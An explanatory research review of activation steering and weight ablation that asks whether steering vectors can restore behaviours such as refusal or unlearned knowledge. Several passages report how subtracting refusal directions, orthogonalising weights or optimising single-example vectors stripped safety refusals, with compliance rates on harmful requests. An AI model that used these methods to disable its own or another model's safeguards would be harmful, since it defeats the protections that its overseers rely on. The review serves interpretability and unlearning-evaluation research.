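# Activation steering after weight ablation: whether editing activations can restore removed behaviour

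## Weights, activations and what it means to remove a behaviour

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs. Weight ablation edits the model's weights, the stored numbers that training produced, so that a behaviour stops. Researchers have combined the two by removing a behaviour from the weights, such as the tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and then steering the edited model to see whether the behaviour returns, which it sometimes does. How much this reveals about the edit depends on what the edit took away, and people use "removed" to mean several different things.

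### The residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. At every token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early steering work, this vector has 1,600 entries and starts as an embedding that represents the token and its position in the sequence.

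Each layer holds two kinds of component, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both read the stream, compute something from it and add the result back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lightly adapted here, one layer does the following:

h_mid = h_in + Attn(h_in)

h_out = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

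No component erases what an earlier one wrote. It can only add, although it may add something that cancels an earlier contribution. The stream at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus the sum of everything that the components have added up to that point. After the last layer a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly changes how heavily each contribution counts.)

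Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that the MLP works only on the current position. The MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function and the b terms are constants. It consists of many neurons working in parallel. A neuron's row of W₁ determines what it responds to in the stream, and its column of W₂ determines what it adds when it responds. Barez and colleagues note that MLPs often retrieve facts.

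Each head and each neuron has its own fixed way of reading from the stream and writing to it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a writer–reader pair, in which one component writes into the part of the space that a later component reads. Below, a writer is a component that adds a given direction to the stream, and a reader is a later component that responds to that direction. The stream does not record where a contribution came from, so a vector from outside the model can also act on a reader.

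### Weights and activations

The matrices in these formulas are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors the model computes from a particular input using these weights, and they change with every token. The residual stream and the outputs of heads and MLPs are all activations.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as a landscape of possible behaviours and the activations as the path the model takes through it on one occasion. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) reshapes the landscape, while steering deflects the path. Steering is therefore easy to undo, because the model returns to its original state once the vector is no longer added. A weight edit is stored in the weights file, so every copy of that file includes it.

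Activation steering may be able to counteract a weight edit because the edit affects the output only through the activations it changes. If the edited weights no longer produce some activation, an experimenter with access to the running model may still be able to add it directly.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector v has the same number of entries as the residual stream. During a run the experimenter picks a layer and replaces the activation h at that layer with

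h′ = h + αv

where α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

The most common way to obtain v is the difference in means. One collects inputs that have some feature and inputs that lack it, runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the feature) − mean(h without it)

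Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones to find a vector for refusal. At every layer and each token position after the instruction, they computed a candidate vector by subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, which cancels whatever the two sets share on average. They then used a smaller held-out set to choose the candidate that worked best. The vector points from the harmless average to the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Adding it at full length (α = 1) therefore moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one.

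Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced this simple form of the technique in *Activation Addition* (2023). They computed a vector by taking the difference between the activations of two prompts. When they added the vector from "Love" and "Hate" to the activations of a model continuing the words "I hate you because", the continuation changed from an insult to a declaration of love. Earlier researchers had also steered language models with vectors, but they had searched for each vector by gradient descent, a slow numerical optimisation, whereas the new method needed only ordinary runs of the model.

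Later the same year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. To reduce noise, they computed the steering vector by averaging over hundreds of prompt pairs instead of relying on one. The two prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end. They then added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the answer that accepts human correction from 0.57 to 0.83. The same procedure had almost no effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user (0.63 before, 0.60 after). Large multipliers made the text worse.

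*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) also notes that contrastive activation addition adds a fixed amount regardless of how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so α alone does not determine the result. This probably matters more after a weight edit, because the edit may have changed how much of the behaviour the model shows before steering. A strength that worked on the original model may therefore not be right for the edited one.

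### Three ways of taking a behaviour out of the weights

Weight orthogonalisation prevents every component of a model from writing a chosen direction to the residual stream. The editor chooses the direction, often by difference in means, and removes the part of each matrix's output that lies along it, for every matrix that writes to the stream. Arditi and colleagues list these as the token and positional embeddings and the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, and they also edit any output biases. The matrices that read from the stream are unchanged, so any that responded to the direction before the edit would still respond if the direction appeared.

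Directional ablation has the same effect as weight ablation but leaves the weights unchanged. It subtracts the component along the direction from the activations at every layer and position while the model runs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats the two methods as mathematically identical in effect but notes that they correspond to different threats. Directional ablation requires control of the running model, whereas weight ablation produces altered weights that anybody can copy.

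Pruning sets selected weights to zero and leaves the rest at their trained values. It can target single weights, neurons or whole attention heads. Pruning a neuron completely deletes both its row of W₁, which reads its input, and its column of W₂, which writes its output. Leaving other components unchanged can be a serious gap, because transformers may represent the same information in many components at once, as Barez and colleagues warn. They also describe pruning concept-related neurons as often brittle, because it suppresses a concept without eliminating it, and the model may relearn or reactivate the concept later.

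Unlearning trains the model further to try to remove chosen knowledge. The trainers assemble a forget set of material the model should no longer know and typically run gradient ascent on it, so that each step makes that material less probable. This can shift every weight in the network slightly, without guaranteeing a large change in any particular part. The objective constrains what the model outputs on the forget set, and many different internal changes could satisfy it.

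The word "unlearning" also covers methods that aim for suppression rather than deletion. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates removal-intended methods, which change the weights, from suppression-intended ones, which may instead act on the input, hidden state or output scores. The survey gives a practical reason to settle for suppression, which is that thorough removal often requires changing all the parameters. This is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful.

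### What "removed" can mean

In its weakest sense, "removed" means that the behaviour no longer appears when testers question the edited model. Such a test covers only the prompts they tried and does not examine the model's internals. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning", points out that a model with suppressed outputs may retain the same knowledge in paraphrase, or abilities that derive from it. Barez and colleagues report a similar argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in place, and that later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can accidentally bring the suppressed behaviour back.

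A stronger claim is that the mechanism has stopped working. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the way activations, and the transformations applied to them, are organised to produce a behaviour. An edit may disable a mechanism by breaking a single link in it. For example, orthogonalising weights against a refusal direction stops components from writing along that direction but leaves the components that read from it in place. It is also hard to know whether the whole mechanism has been found. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

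The strongest claim is that the knowledge behind the behaviour is gone. *Position* proposes that, to meet this standard, the edited model should resemble a model trained on the same data without the part to be forgotten. That retrained model might still answer questions about the forgotten topic confidently, using related evidence in the remaining data. A model that refuses every such question could therefore fail the test.

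Fully retraining a large model without the relevant data is usually too expensive to use as a check, but in a few cases developers left the data out from the start. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and others, who filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, the models were still resistant to learning the capability. This gives some indication of how a model behaves when it never had the knowledge, but it concerns relearning and does not test steering.

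A behaviour can be removed in one of these senses but not in another. A model may lose one fact but keep its general machinery for recalling facts, in which case it will probably produce a fluent wrong answer. It may also keep the fact but lose the route by which a question normally reaches it. Some behaviours are also hard to describe as knowledge. Refusal is more a disposition than a body of information, so the mechanism is mostly what matters, while for a forget set of private or dangerous facts, people want to remove the knowledge itself.

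### Restoration and override

A steering vector that brings the output back is restoring the behaviour if it makes the model use machinery or knowledge that survived the weight edit, and overriding the edit if it forces the output without the original machinery or knowledge. The output text can be the same in both cases.

Suppose a model has unlearned the capital of France, and a vector makes it answer "Paris" again. If the experimenter built the vector from prompts whose answer is Paris, the vector may simply raise the score of that word, perhaps even when the question is about Italy. In that case, the model has recalled nothing. If the vector came from unrelated questions, and the edited model now answers correctly about France, Italy and a hundred other countries, it is much harder to see how a single vector could have supplied all those answers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026)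 uses the second kind of design. It derives the vectors from auxiliary data, uses the original forget set only for evaluation, and interprets the recovery of forgotten answers as a sign that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) studies the same question in image classifiers using a different method. It takes features of a forgotten class from the original model's activations, inserts them into the unlearned model at the same layer, and counts a rise in accuracy on that class as evidence of suppression. Such a rise shows that the layers after the insertion can still use the features. It is weaker evidence about the earlier layers, because the experimenter supplied the features those layers would have had to compute.

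Refusal shows that a single case can involve both. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector to an unedited Gemma model, the model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous. Later components apparently produced a refusal as usual, although nothing in the request called for one. If the same vector made an orthogonalised model refuse, that would be evidence that the later components had survived, but it would be little evidence of whether the model could still tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

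Barez and colleagues caution that steering may work through unintended pathways and does not by itself explain the mechanism. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes three increasingly strong interpretations of a steered answer and sets out the evidence each one needs. When steering brings back a behaviour that an edit had removed, the output alone does not show what the edit did. The edit may only have stopped the behaviour from appearing, or it may have disabled the mechanism or removed the knowledge.

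## How an added vector changes what a model does

An added vector can change a model's output only through the components that run after it. The vector may reactivate those components if a weight edit has left them intact, but it may have nothing to act on if the edit has damaged them. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how the rest of the network responds to a vector that none of its own components produced.

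### Concepts as directions

Steering by addition relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which Park, Choe and Veitch formalised in 2024. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is an activation, the dot product d·h (the sum of the products of their matching entries) gives the component of h along d. Under the hypothesis, this number tracks how strongly the concept is present, so an experimenter can measure the concept by computing d·h and strengthen it by adding a positive multiple of d to h.

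Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from steering itself. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, computed difference-in-means vectors for refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest, Gemma 2 2B, normally answered 99% of a set of harmless requests but refused all of them when the vector was added at every token. Subtracting the vector raised the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer from 0% to 80%. Fixed vectors can also produce much broader changes. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained one vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B without changing the weights. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 14.3% to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% that full fine-tuning reached. This is weaker support for the hypothesis, because an optimiser found the vectors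 and each one may not represent a concept.

Some concepts are exceptions because they need more than one dimension. Researchers have found, for instance, that models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which a single direction cannot describe. A behaviour may also have several directions. Cheng and colleagues obtained refusal vectors by three methods. All three worked, but the vectors' cosine similarities (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) were only 0.10 to 0.42. Jacob and Turner reported in 2024 that they had found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that made a model write code. By contrast, when Sinii and colleagues trained further reasoning vectors at right angles to the first, accuracy fell with each one.

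A direction that encodes a concept does not always work as a control. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, cite earlier work in which steering vectors pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50% of inputs. They argue that a concept can be easy to read from the activations but hard to steer, because steering also depends on how the later layers respond.

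### What one layer does with the vector

Suppose an experimenter adds s = αv to the residual stream at every token position, just before some layer. The layer first normalises the stream. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by r, the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by a trained weight γ. The components of the layer therefore receive x + t, where

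x = γ ⊙ h / r

t = γ ⊙ s / r

and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Because r is computed from h + s, a larger vector makes r larger and shrinks everything else in the stream. If s is at right angles to h and equally long, the original content reaches the layer at 71% of its usual size. If s is three times as long, the figure is 32%. This may be one reason why strong steering degrades text. Normalisation can also blunt the vector itself. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained at layer 23 or 24 reached only about 21% accuracy, while the neighbouring layers reached 35.5% and 38.2%. They traced the problem to the normalisation at the start of layer 25: a vector inserted just after it did about as well as one trained at layer 25.

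Each attention head then does two separate jobs. Its query and key weights (QK) decide how much each position attends to each other position, and its value and output weights (OV) decide what the head copies from the positions it attends to. If M is the product of the query and key matrices, the score that position i gives to position j is x_i M x_j, leaving out a constant factor. With the vector added it becomes

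x_i M x_j + x_i M t + t M x_j + t M t

The head converts its scores into attention weights with a softmax, which ignores any amount added equally to all the scores for a given i. If r is about the same at every position, the second and fourth terms are the same for every j and cancel, so the vector's only remaining contribution is t M x_j. This term does not depend on i, so the vector can make some tokens attract more attention, but only from all positions at once. It can make different positions attend to different tokens only through its effects on earlier layers.

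The values are simpler. Head h replaces its usual output with

Σ_j a_ij (x_j + t) W_OV = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV + t W_OV

where a_ij are the attention weights, and the last term follows because they sum to 1. Whatever the head attends to, it adds the same extra vector t W_OV to the stream. Cheng and colleagues call the fixed part of this term, (v ⊙ γ)W_OV, the head's steering value vector. The input affects how large the contribution is, through r, but not its direction.

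In the MLP that follows, the added vector t shifts each neuron's input by w·t, where w is the neuron's input weight vector. This shift may activate a neuron that was just below its threshold but not one that was far below it. The effect therefore depends on the prompt, unlike the constant term from the values.

The vector s also affects the output directly. Unless some component cancels it, s is still in the residual stream after the last layer, where the final matrix uses it to change each token's score by a fixed amount. Researchers can see this effect by multiplying the vector by the final matrix and listing the tokens whose scores rise most, a technique known as the logit lens.

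### Blocking one path at a time

The algebra shows which effects are possible but not which of them matter. To find out, Cheng and colleagues blocked the paths separately while steering refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added the vector on 100 harmless prompts to cause refusals, and subtracted it on 100 harmful ones to prevent them. With nothing blocked, steering worked on 80 to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set.

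To freeze QK, they ran the model twice for every token it generated. They saved the attention weights from the first run, which had no added vector. In the second run, they added the vector but made every head use the saved weights, and they took the next token from this run. They froze OV the same way, but saved the value vectors instead. They also tried two narrower ways of blocking the vector. One subtracted the normalised steering vector from the input to every head's value weights, and the other subtracted the vector from the input to every MLP.

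| Path blocked | Average fall in steering success (percentage points) | Range over models and prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores (QK) | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
| All changes to the values (OV) | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
| Steering value vectors only | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| Direct effect on the MLPs | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

The figures add up to more than 100 because the blocks overlap. Freezing OV removes the steering value vectors and also every change that reaches the values through earlier heads and MLPs. Removing the steering value vectors alone accounted for about 73% of the loss from freezing OV, so most of what the heads passed on was the constant term. The averages may not hold in another model because the losses varied widely. For example, blocking the direct effect on the MLPs caused a loss of 23 points on harmful prompts in Gemma and 76 in Llama.

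The steering value vectors are often easier to interpret than the vector they come from. For Gemma, the researchers trained one refusal vector by making refusals more likely on prompts that called for them. Under the logit lens, this vector gave meaningless fragments, including the Italian word for "disambiguation". After it had passed through the value and output weights of individual heads, the top tokens included "forbidding", "prohibition" and "malignant". In one head the sign was reversed, so steering towards refusal removed harm-related content there. At least part of the vector's effect on refusal therefore comes from the weights of the later heads. Zeroing those heads would remove their contribution without changing the vector.

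Those later components are also a fairly small part of the network. Cheng and colleagues treated each link from one component's output to a later component's input as an edge, and used gradients to estimate how much each edge contributed. They then steered the model while holding all but the most important edges at their unsteered values. About 10% of the edges recovered 85% of the effect, and the remaining 90% recovered almost nothing. Despite their low cosine similarities, the three kinds of refusal vector used largely the same edges, with about 90% or more overlap between smaller and larger circuits. Edges found for one vector also worked for the others, whereas a random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. If the pattern holds for other behaviours, an edit that damages the shared edges would probably stop several steering vectors from working, and extracting a vector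 by a different method would not help much.

The study covers only refusal, at one steering layer in each model. Refusal may be unusually well suited to the value path, since a constant signal can be enough to make a model decline. A behaviour that depends on retrieving a word from a particular place in the prompt could rely more on QK.

Steering can change attention patterns. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vector to make Gemma 2 2B mention dates and publication details. They added it at every token after layer 10 and examined attention in layer 11 while the model answered a question about baking a cake. Three of the eight heads almost stopped attending to the words of the instruction, and attention moved to the beginning-of-sequence token. This fits the expansion above, where the surviving term makes every position attend more to certain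 tokens. A second vector, trained to act on only the first two and last two prompt tokens, left the patterns mostly unchanged. Such a vector influences later text mainly through the keys and values that the model stores for the prompt.

These results are compatible with the small loss from freezing QK. Cheng and colleagues tested whether refusal steering needs the changes in attention, while Bao and colleagues observed, in a single example with a different kind of vector, that changes occur. Changes that the steering does not need may still harm other abilities. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding vectors at every token cut accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems from 97% to 6.6%, while adding them at only four prompt tokens left it at 78.2%. Some of the lost answers were programs that would have computed the right number, but the scoring counted them as wrong. At half strength, the vectors added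 at every token left accuracy at 82%. So if steering fails to restore an ability in an edited model, the edit may have destroyed the ability, or the vector may have disrupted what was left of it.

### Vectors trained at different layers

The same kind of vector can work in quite different ways depending on the layer where it is added. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for all layers together, and also trained a single vector at one layer at a time, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In Qwen, most layers gave a large improvement. The best layer reached about 40% accuracy, and the last reached 29.4%.

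Only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow the last layer, so a vector added at that point can only raise or lower token scores. In Qwen it mainly raised the score of "To", and almost all of the effect fell on the first word of the answer. When the researchers removed the vector and appended "To" to the prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. The model still had to solve the problems, and the vector only made it start in a way that was more likely to succeed. Output-level steering can therefore draw on surviving abilities without acting on the components responsible for them, because the model reads the word it was pushed into writing.

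A vector inserted one layer earlier did better, reaching 36.9% in Qwen. It passed through only one remaining layer, so the researchers could trace its route. Inserting it after attention kept more than half of the gain. Inserting it into the queries or keys of any one head did little. Inserting it only into the values of one head recovered the full effect, but that head's contribution is again the constant term, so this amounts to adding a fixed vector just before the MLP. A vector trained directly at that point reached 38.8%. The route in Llama was less clear. Skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head supplied the rest.

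Vectors added at different layers seem to change the intermediate activations in different ways but have a similar effect by the end of the network. A comparison of outputs alone would miss the earlier differences. Sinii and colleagues measured the change that a vector caused at each later layer and compared it with the vector they had trained there. For the vector at layer 14 of Qwen, the cosine similarity was 0.53 at the next layer and 0.13 five layers on, which suggests that early vectors do not work by turning into the later ones. By the end of the network, however, the average changes caused by vectors at all layers except the last had similarities of at least 0.75 to one another. The change caused by the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to them.

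When steering an edited model, the layer where the vector is added determines which components can still respond to it. A vector added before a damaged layer passes through that layer, although the running sum carries part of the vector past it. Adding the vector after the layer avoids the damage but also skips whatever the layer would normally have contributed.

A vector from the original model may not work in an edited one. Sinii and colleagues moved vectors between related models that differed in their fine-tuning. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement that its own vectors gave. At 7 billion parameters the figure was 55%, and vectors from the mathematics version made the instruction-tuned model worse. Vectors often still work after further training, but not always, so a failed transfer does not show that the behaviour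 has gone.

### Sharp directions

Even in an undamaged model, a steering vector may have erratic effects. Azizi and colleagues looked for the cause in the way the output responds to small changes in the vector itself. They chose a target token for the start of the reply, such as "I" for refusals that begin "I can't help", and defined a loss L as the average of −log p(target) over a set of prompts. They then studied the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the steering vector, which they call the steering Hessian. If e is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ, a small step δ along e changes the loss as follows:

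L(v + δe) ≈ L(v) + δ(g·e) + ½λδ²

where g is the gradient, or slope, at v. Sharp directions are the eigenvectors for which λ is largest in absolute value. Along them the slope changes quickly, so a prediction made from a small push soon goes wrong. In the authors' derivation the main part of the matrix comes from the Jacobian of the later layers, which records how much each token score changes when each entry of the activation changes. Directions are sharp mostly because the later layers amplify them, and the amplification varies from one input to the next.

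The researchers took steering vectors made by contrastive activation addition in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and subtracted each vector's components along the 15 sharpest of 3,584 or 4,096 directions. These components held 1 to 5% of the vector's squared norm, equivalent to 10 to 22% of its length. The cleaned vector pointed almost the same way as the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.974, but had a different effect when the model wrote longer text. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, the original vector shifted the next-token probabilities three to four times as far from the unsteered model's as the cleaned one did. The cleaned vector also scored better on the intended behaviour in all 25 generation tests, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering, only 36 to 44% with an original vector meant to increase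 refusal, and 88 to 98% with the cleaned version.

Azizi and colleagues go further and call the sharp directions adversarial, because steering with the sharp part alone favoured the wrong token on 53 to 100% of inputs in all 36 conditions. The low end of that range is weak evidence of a reversal, since random vectors favoured the wrong token on 60 to 86% of inputs in most conditions. The results from generated text are more convincing, although weak starting vectors may partly explain them. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from only 20 pairs of examples, and the refusal vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.01 to 0.20 with the direction that Arditi and colleagues' method gives. By contrast, the vectors that Cheng and colleagues built from 128 prompts of each kind readily produced refusals.

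The Jacobian depends on the weights of the later layers, so editing those weights can change which directions are sharp. A vector that steers the original model smoothly might have erratic effects on the edited one, even if the components it relies on are still there. One failed attempt to restore the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that those components are gone.

### A damaged writer and a damaged reader

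A toy network makes the consequences for weight ablation concrete. Let a writer add 5d to the stream when a request is harmful and nothing otherwise. A later reader computes

relu(d·h − 2)

where relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The reader writes its result along another direction, u, and the components after it turn u into a refusal. Assume that nothing else writes along d or u, and ignore normalisation.

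On a harmful request d·h is 5, so the reader outputs 5 − 2 = 3 and adds 3u to the stream. If an experimenter sets the writer's weights to zero, the reader receives 0. Since 0 − 2 is negative, it outputs 0, and the model no longer refuses. If the experimenter then adds 5d, the reader outputs 3 again and everything after it runs as before. This is restoration, because the surviving reader again computes its original output. But the experimenter adds 5d on every request, so the model now refuses harmless ones too.

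The size of the added vector also matters. Adding 2d or less has no effect, which could make it look as if the reader no longer works. Adding 10d gives 8, a value the intact network never produced. A restored answer is easier to interpret when the added vector is about as large as the writer's usual contribution.

Suppose instead that the writer is intact and the reader's weights are zero. The reader now outputs 0 for every input, so adding a multiple of d cannot restore the refusal through it. The experimenter can still add 3u after the point where the reader used to write. The later components then receive exactly what they received before the ablation, and the refusal returns. This is an override with respect to the reader, because the experimenter has supplied the result that the reader should have computed. Adding 3u would work equally well in a network that had never had a reader for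 d.

Actual edits often fall between these two cases. For example, if further training raises the reader's threshold from 2 to 6 and leaves the writer alone, the writer's 5d no longer has any effect. Adding 4d brings d·h to 9, and the reader gives 3 again. Both parts were still present, and the vector made up for the higher threshold. Pruning might instead remove one of two identical readers that together gave 6. The remaining reader still gives 3, and adding 3d raises its output to 6, which restores the original total even though one reader is missing. Successful steering therefore does not show that the edit changed nothing downstream.

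A fixed vector can restore many different facts if it restores a signal they all depend on. Suppose a network has one neuron for each country, which computes relu(d·h + c·h − 7) from the activation h and writes the name of the capital. Here c is the direction for that country, and a question about the country puts 5 along c. The direction d is a general signal to recall something, and an earlier component normally puts 5 along it. For a question about France, the French neuron outputs 5 + 5 − 7 = 3, while the Italian neuron outputs 0 because 5 + 0 − 7 is negative. If an edit deletes the component that writes d, every neuron outputs 0, and adding 5d on every question restores the right capital for each. If the edit deletes the French neuron instead, adding 5d does nothing for France, and only a vector that already contains "Paris" will produce the answer.

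## When a steered answer shows that a behaviour had survived

The usual argument from a steering experiment is short. An edited model no longer shows some behaviour, an experimenter adds a vector, the behaviour returns, and the experimenter concludes that the edit had left it in place. This needs one more premise, namely that the vector would not have produced the behaviour in a model that really had lost it. Let S mean that the behaviour survived the edit, G that it is gone, and R that steering brought it back. By Bayes' rule,

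P(S | R) / P(G | R) = [P(R | S) / P(R | G)] × [P(S) / P(G)]

The first bracket is the factor by which successful steering should raise the odds that the behaviour had survived. Suppose steering succeeds in 60% of models that still have the behaviour. If it also succeeds in 50% of models that have lost it, the factor is only 1.2, so a success is very weak evidence of survival. If a better experimental design reduces the success rate in models that have lost the behaviour to 5%, the factor rises to 12.

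### Vectors that contain the answer

P(R | G) can be close to 1 when the experimenter optimises the vector on the desired answer. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze the smallest GPT-2 model and used gradient descent to find, for each chosen sentence, a vector that made the sentence as probable as possible. When they gave the model only a start-of-text token and added the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, it reproduced the sentences almost word for word, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. The score was only 34 when they added the vector at the embedding and 7 at the output head.

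Subramani and colleagues suspected that the model already contained the information needed to produce the sentences. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) reports that optimised vectors could also reproduce sequences of up to 28 random tokens nearly perfectly. There was no reason for the model to contain these sequences, so their content must have come from the vectors. Ordinary text of the same length was easier to recover, which suggests that the model's knowledge of language helped. But most forgotten facts fit into far fewer than 28 tokens, so when a vector optimised to produce a forgotten answer succeeds, that is almost no evidence that the model had kept the answer.

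Optimised prompts raise the same problem, because the prompt itself may supply the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an earlier attack in which a 100-token prefix brought an unlearned model to about 55% accuracy on some 1,300 multiple-choice biology questions. Specifying that many correct answers takes roughly 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens can hold about 1,500. The prefix therefore had room for the answers, but the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have encoded most of them. A second experiment is more persuasive. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, optimised a prefix on that model using seven of the questions, and then gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose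 from 39.9% to 53.8%, though some of this gain may still have come from knowledge that it already had and rarely used.

Vectors built by averaging probably carry much less. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits (a score of 90.8, against 87.9 for a prompted Llama model) but did far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires specific facts. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared 12 tasks in six models and found that steering worked best where the unsteered model was already fairly accurate, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. It concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities. We would expect such correlations if that were true, but they don't prove it.

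Even a vector optimised on one example can elicit hundreds of different replies whose content that example could not have supplied. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained on one harmful request, some to make a compliant reply more likely and others to make the refusal less likely. The best of 24 such vectors led Gemma 2 2B to comply with 96.9% of a separate set of harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector produced 93.1% compliance, compared with 30.0% from starting the model's reply with compliant words.

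### Pushing a suppressor aside

Some edits may leave an ability intact and add a component that blocks it. Anything that disrupts the blocking component will then release the ability, including a steering vector unrelated to that ability. The experimenter would be right to conclude that the ability survived, but wrong to claim that the vector replaced a missing signal or that later components respond to its direction.

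Large vectors are the most likely to cause damage that looks like recovery, partly because normalisation shrinks everything else in the residual stream. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that three random directions did not affect refusals when the added vector was shorter than the activation. At a dose larger than the activation, one of the three partly broke down the model's refusals, and the model answered 16 of 30 questions wrongly. An experimenter who counts every non-refusal as a return of the removed behaviour will mistake this damage for recovery.

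### The same answer from a different computation

A steering vector may also produce the original answer through a different computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, by Shih, Winnicki and Darve of Stanford University, examines whether successful steering recreates the activation a model produces when it performs a task naturally. The researchers removed nothing from the weights, so the ability was certainly present and they could compare a steered run with a natural one.

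The researchers first showed what happens when a model uses an edited activation. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activation at the token recording this bit, changing it within a 16-dimensional subspace so that it encoded the opposite value, and left the printed text unchanged. If the model computes from the stored bit, it should apply the next move to the altered state. The model did so on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after equivalent edits in random subspaces. When the researchers changed the next move, the predicted state changed accordingly, so the edit had not inserted a fixed answer.

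They then tested function vectors, steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads. In the first version of the state task, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of held-out items. Its median cosine similarity to the edit above was 0.25, and at most about 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that stored the state, so it did not make the same edit, although the output alone might suggest that it had.

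The main comparison used two ordinary language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a query. In the shuffled prompts, the same ten answers appeared beside the wrong inputs, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers built each vector from 45 correct prompts, chose a layer and strength on separate data, and tried to repair 64 new shuffled prompts. They measured the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and another answer from the same set.

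As a reference, they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. They copied the activation at the final token of the correct prompt into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later one. The model then preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts in both tasks. The table gives the effect of the other changes as a fraction of the gain from patching.

| Change made to the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
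|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Natural activation copied at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Vector for the other task, same length as the steering vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length as the steering vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

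At the chosen layer in Qwen, the activations from the correct and shuffled prompts differed by a median of 2.74. The steering vector was 77 times as long, at 210.80. In Llama, the median difference was 0.78 and the steering vector's length was 20.22, or 26 times as long.

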